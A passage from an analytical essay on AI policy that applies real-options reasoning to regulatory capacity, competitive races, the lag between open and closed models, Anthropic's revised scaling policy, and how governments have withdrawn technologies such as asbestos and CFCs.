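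People who want strict rules now may suspect that capacity-building suits the industry because it postpones the duties that would cost companies most. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported a larger role for the government's testing centre, and neither objected to the principle of the Biden reporting rule. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so its supporters should back these measures while they campaign for more. That works if legislators treat capacity as a first step, but it hurts the campaign if they treat it as a substitute for stricter rules.

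Companies can also reveal less than they appear to. Zvi worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could game compulsory risk reports, and points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and another for its own policy. He also thinks the evaluators inside AI companies have not received the full access the companies promised.

But strict duties need capacity too. OpenAI's proposed 2026 federal framework includes audits and tests for severe risks, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". A government that imposed every duty at once would have nobody to check the results. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, raise the same worry about Europe, where regulators may lack the expertise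 to enforce precautionary rules.

Building capacity becomes an excuse for delay when nobody specifies what would trigger action. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) thinks it is already time to act. He describes the transparency laws that Anthropic supported as a way to preserve optionality, but says they were "not enough". He now wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, much as it can ground unsafe aircraft. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day be insufficient, but they don't say how to tell when. If-then commitments would help, provided that legislators agree on the trigger before companies have a model that meets it.

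Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with the capacity to regulate will find reasons to use it. Bullock concedes that he can't rule this out, but replies that the public may suddenly demand regulation anyway, and that companies would then be better off with a competent regulator. Romano's evidence on laws passed after financial crises supports him. Winter and Bullock also rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

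That safeguard is weak if the politicians are the ones misusing the power. Winter and Bullock write that the US Department of War appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They left wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, and suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. A reader of Bullock's article adds that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, a main US technology regulator, which makes it harder to build an expert staff there.

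A bad government could do much more harm with some of these measures than with others. A testing laboratory is hard to use against political opponents, while the power to shut down a company's models is easy to misuse and may be hard to take back. Legislators could therefore make the laboratory permanent and give the shutdown power an expiry date.

Finally, the capacity may go unused. Winter and Bullock admit that most of their measures will prove redundant if AI progress stalls. This alone doesn't make them a waste. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments will agree to slow AI down, that a slowdown that holds is worth 1,000 units, and that verification tools would raise its chance of holding from 20% to 50%. The tools are worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30 units, even though there is a 90% chance that nobody will ever use them. If rivalry between countries cuts the chance of an agreement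 to 1%, the same tools are worth only 3 units.

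## Rivals, successors and whether the option will be used

In Arrow and Fisher's model, nobody else can build on the land while the government waits for more information, and the officials who later receive that information want the same things as those who decided to wait. AI companies and governments can rarely count on either condition. A rival may take the irreversible step first, and whoever is in charge later may ignore the information or respond to it badly.

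### How competition erodes the value of waiting

In the widget example, building the factory now was worth $600 and waiting a year was worth $773. Suppose the market has room for only one factory and a rival might take the site during the year. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth $773 × (1 − q), so the firm should build at once when q is above about 22%.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two simple ways to represent a rival, as a steady cost of waiting or as a sudden loss that could come at any time. Both favour earlier investment, but neither explains why the rival enters. The analyst has to assume that the rival is making the same calculation to explain that.

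Suppose two firms want the site, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both apply at the same time. The table shows what each combination is worth to the first firm.

| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm builds now** | $300 | $600 |
| **Firm waits** | $0 | $386 |

Building now is better for each firm whatever the other does. Both therefore apply at once and expect $300 each, although they could have expected $386 each if both had waited. Together they lose $173, the whole value of being able to wait.

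Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition can lead firms to invest earlier in real asset markets. A firm without rivals should often wait for a large profit. In the standard case, it waits until a project is worth twice its cost. Competing firms in Grenadier's model invest when the project is worth barely more than it costs. One reason is that rivals' output lowers the price, so a firm gains less by waiting. Firms may also race to build first. If each expects the other to build at a given moment, it does better to build slightly earlier, and this continues until being first brings no extra gain.

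A race to invest first is not inevitable. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) finds that pre-emption drives the net present value of investment down to zero if firms invest whenever the price reaches a fixed level. The model has other equilibria (outcomes in which no firm gains by changing its plan) where firms weigh the danger of pre-emption against the value of waiting. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) likewise treats mutual pre-emption as a loss that firms can sometimes avoid.

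Whether the two firms avoid a race to apply early can depend on how fast they can respond to each other. If each firm could see the other's application and match it before the site was awarded, applying early would lead to a coin toss worth $300, while waiting together would be worth $386, so neither would have a reason to go first. Similarly, tools for verifying a slowdown in AI matter because a company that can quickly detect a rival's cheating has less to fear from waiting.

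Racing is worse for the public if companies ignore part of the harm to others, because a release that just breaks even for the company is then a net loss for society.

### What the gap between open and closed models measures

A rival also changes how much harm one company can prevent by waiting. Suppose a company withholds a model's weights for a period, and there is a chance q that someone else publishes an equivalent model at the end of it, whatever the company has learned. For a wholly irreversible step, waiting then pays when

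**B < p × H × L × (1 − q)**

In the worked example with L at 0.5, the right-hand side falls from 30 to 15 if q is 50%, and to 6 if q is 80%. Waiting costs 10, so it stops being worthwhile once q passes two thirds.

Nobody has measured q for AI, but researchers have measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on an index that combines many tests. The gap would be six months if the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

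The four-month figure probably understates the gap in overall ability between open and closed models. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The figure also leaves out closed models that companies have not released. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The private scores may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because some testers run open models through outside providers whose versions can perform slightly worse.

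Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of models' hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent Chinese open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns against applying this result to other abilities, and even within hacking, the gap varies with the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later Chinese model that set a record for open models but remained far behind the leading American ones at attacking software.

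All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models are at now, so they do not show how long today's closed models will stay ahead. AISI points out that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The estimates also apply to a world in which the leading companies keep releasing their models. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the gap opens when a leading company deploys an advance and closes as others work out how the company achieved it. *Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, helps them do this. Without it, they would be at a serious disadvantage because they have far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025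 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that withheld a model entirely, rather than just its weights, might therefore delay its rivals as well as itself.

Other closed developers may be a more immediate problem than open ones. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on the index, while the average gap between open and closed models was eight points. If one of these companies stops, another can reach the same level soon after.

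Withholding one model may therefore delay a dangerous ability without preventing it. Suppose the harm of 300 would build up evenly over ten years and an equally dangerous open model will certainly appear after four months. A company that withholds its own weights then prevents only four months of harm, or 10. At a 20% chance of harm, the expected benefit of withholding is 2, much less than its cost of 10.

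The delay is more valuable if others use it to prepare. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If hospitals could fix enough flaws in four months to prevent 30% of the harm, the delay would be worth 0.2 × 300 × 0.3 = 18, even if a rival were certain to follow. This gain comes from repairs rather than learning, and it depends on giving defenders access to the closed model or its findings.

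### Should one company stop alone?

Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards but will now adopt certain stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting model weights against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

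The old pledge had been weaker than many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened the exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets out the argument against one company pausing alone. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

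A strict pledge can also discourage honesty, because a company that must stop if it admits a model is dangerous has a reason to find the model safe. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an open admission to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome the new policy's regular risk reports, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

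A company that uses its rivals' behaviour to excuse its own may help to bring about the outcome it fears. Suppose that five companies could each publish a dangerous model, and each thinks that every other company has an independent 50% chance of doing so. Each then puts the chance that at least one of the other four will publish at 94%, and concludes that its own restraint would prevent only about 6% of the expected harm. All five publish, although they might all have held back if they had trusted one another.

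Restraint can also influence governments and other companies. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led governments to act. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's argument also assumes that its presence at the frontier improves safety more than it speeds up the race, which may be true, but Anthropic stands to profit from believing it.

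How much rivals matter depends heavily on how long a pause lasts. Most of the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on their own work in 2026 lasted about a month or less. A company can pause that long without losing much of its position, so rivals' actions are a poor excuse for refusing to investigate a specific warning. But in September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown to gain "an extra year or two", and no company with a lead of a few months could gain that much time by pausing on its own.

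For longer delays, a promise to stop if others stop is more realistic than an unconditional pledge or no pledge at all. Anthropic's policy includes such commitments, which apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. They resemble the case of the two factory firms, each of which can see and match the other's move. The alternative condition, a clear lead, may rarely be met while four companies are so close together.

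Williams and Freund argued in March that if Anthropic's real problem was collective action, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei has since called for coordination and legal speed limits, which partly answers this criticism. A harder test is whether Anthropic would accept a binding rule that made it lose its own position, and his calls don't show that it would.

### When someone else makes the later decision

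Even without rivals, the value of waiting depends on the decision that follows. In the worked example, waiting and learning the truth is worth 80 because the decision-maker then drops a harmful step. If the official in charge next year would drop it only half the time, waiting is worth 50. If the chance of dropping it is below one sixth, waiting is worth less than the 30 from acting at once.

Successors can also block steps they should allow. Suppose that, once the findings are public, the next government reacts to newspaper coverage instead of the evidence, and blocks 30% of both harmful and good steps. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. It would have been worth 20 if there had been no findings and the next government had gone ahead. Quasi-option value can't be negative for someone who is free to ignore new information, but today's government can't make its successor ignore the findings.

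That seems to favour binding successors now. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids one version of the problem because their regulator never has a reason to abandon it, but they assume that the regulator's aims stay the same, and an election can change those aims. A government that distrusts the next one might pass a law that is hard to repeal and accept the loss of flexibility. But governments commonly think that their opponents would decide badly, and a government that is wrong about this will entrench its own mistakes.

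### Does survival keep the best options open?

The same difficulty arises on the largest scale in *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure what a good future would be should value humanity's ability to find out and steer toward it. Extinction would permanently end that ability, while survivors could study the question for centuries and still stop if they found that continuing would be a mistake. On this argument, even someone unsure whether the future will be good has a reason to prevent extinction.

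Critics reply that the option would be used least in the futures where it is needed most, because survival keeps the choice open for whoever holds power later, not for us. If those people are wise and kind, the future will probably go well and they will seldom need to stop. If they are cruel or indifferent, the future may go badly, but they won't want to stop.

A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. A good future is worth 100, a bad one −100 and stopping 0.

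| Who decides later | Chance | Chance that continuing is bad | Would they stop? | Expected loss from bad futures if nobody stops | Loss avoided by the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 80% | 5% | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Indifferent people | 20% | 60% | No | 12 | 0 |

In this example, the ability to stop avoids only 4 of the 16 points of expected loss. Survival has an expected value of 72, but 68 of those points would be there even if nobody could ever stop. The case for preventing extinction therefore rests mainly on the belief that the future will probably be good. The option offers little reassurance to someone who thinks most futures are bad, or who gives suffering much more weight than happiness.

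Defenders of the argument can say that later generations only need to know more than we do and to care somewhat about what they learn. People have corrected terrible practices before, including legal slavery, although this took centuries and the victims had little say in the timing. The argument also assumes that people can still change course when they learn that they should. If one group has made its power permanent, everyone else's knowledge and goodwill may not help.

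This gives longtermists a reason to improve the people and institutions that will make later decisions, not just to ensure that someone survives to make them. In the example, halving the chance that indifferent people decide would raise the expected value of the future by 11.5 points, nearly three times what the ability to stop contributes. Likewise, an extra year or two before more powerful AI is worth more if those who control AI at the end of it can be voted out, overruled or persuaded.

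### What would make a government stop?

Governments often approve a new technology assuming they can stop it if it proves harmful. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned in 2004 that not every sequence of decisions is a real option. In Tewari's summary of their conditions, an option needs a credible right to act, a limit on losses and a meaningful later decision about whether to use it.

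American asbestos policy failed because the regulator lacked the legal right to act. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, long after doctors had established that the material was deadly. A court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. A government that relies on being able to withdraw an AI system should find out beforehand whether its courts would allow it to do so.

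The limit on losses depends on how quickly harm appears and how far it has spread by then. A trial in ten job centres confines any fault to those ten, but a ministry that moves every job centre to the same system in one year may learn of a fault only after it has affected everyone.

Governments are more likely to neglect the later decision than any other condition, because supporters of a programme with many aims can always claim some success. If an AI system doesn't save money, they can say that it improves the service, and if it doesn't do that, they can say that the next version will. Without a stated test and a date, governments may never have to decide.

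Meanwhile, withdrawing a model gets harder. In the earlier formula, R = 1 − w × (s − c/H), a hosted model had an R of about 0.24, with a 90% chance of withdrawal at a cost of 15. Suppose that after ten years of use, firms have built their work around the model, few workers can do the job without it, and the government has budgeted for the savings and tax revenue. Withdrawal now costs 250, and the chance that anyone orders it has fallen to 30%. R is then 0.98, slightly higher than 0.95 for published weights in the same example, even though the developer still hosts the model and can still switch it off.

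Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because a government should not pay 250 to prevent a harm of 200. But governments may also keep a system that does more harm than withdrawal would. The firms and workers who would lose from withdrawal know who they are and can lobby, while the people the system harms may be scattered and may not know the cause.

Governments have nevertheless stopped profitable technologies. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They later strengthened the treaty, and rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. This was easier because manufacturers could sell substitutes and a fund helped poorer countries with the cost. It also helped that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which reduced the advantage of not joining. Members had to reassess the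 controls at least every four years, which gave them a regular occasion to decide whether to change them.

AI is a harder case, because it has more uses than CFCs and a country that continues alone might gain military power as well as sales. But a government can copy parts of the arrangement. It can require its agencies to keep an older model or trained staff in reserve, which makes stopping easier, and it can set aside money for the firms and workers who would lose. It can also decide in advance which findings would end the programme, as with a trial licensing scheme. These measures are easy to take at the beginning, when few people depend on the system, and much harder once the government needs them.
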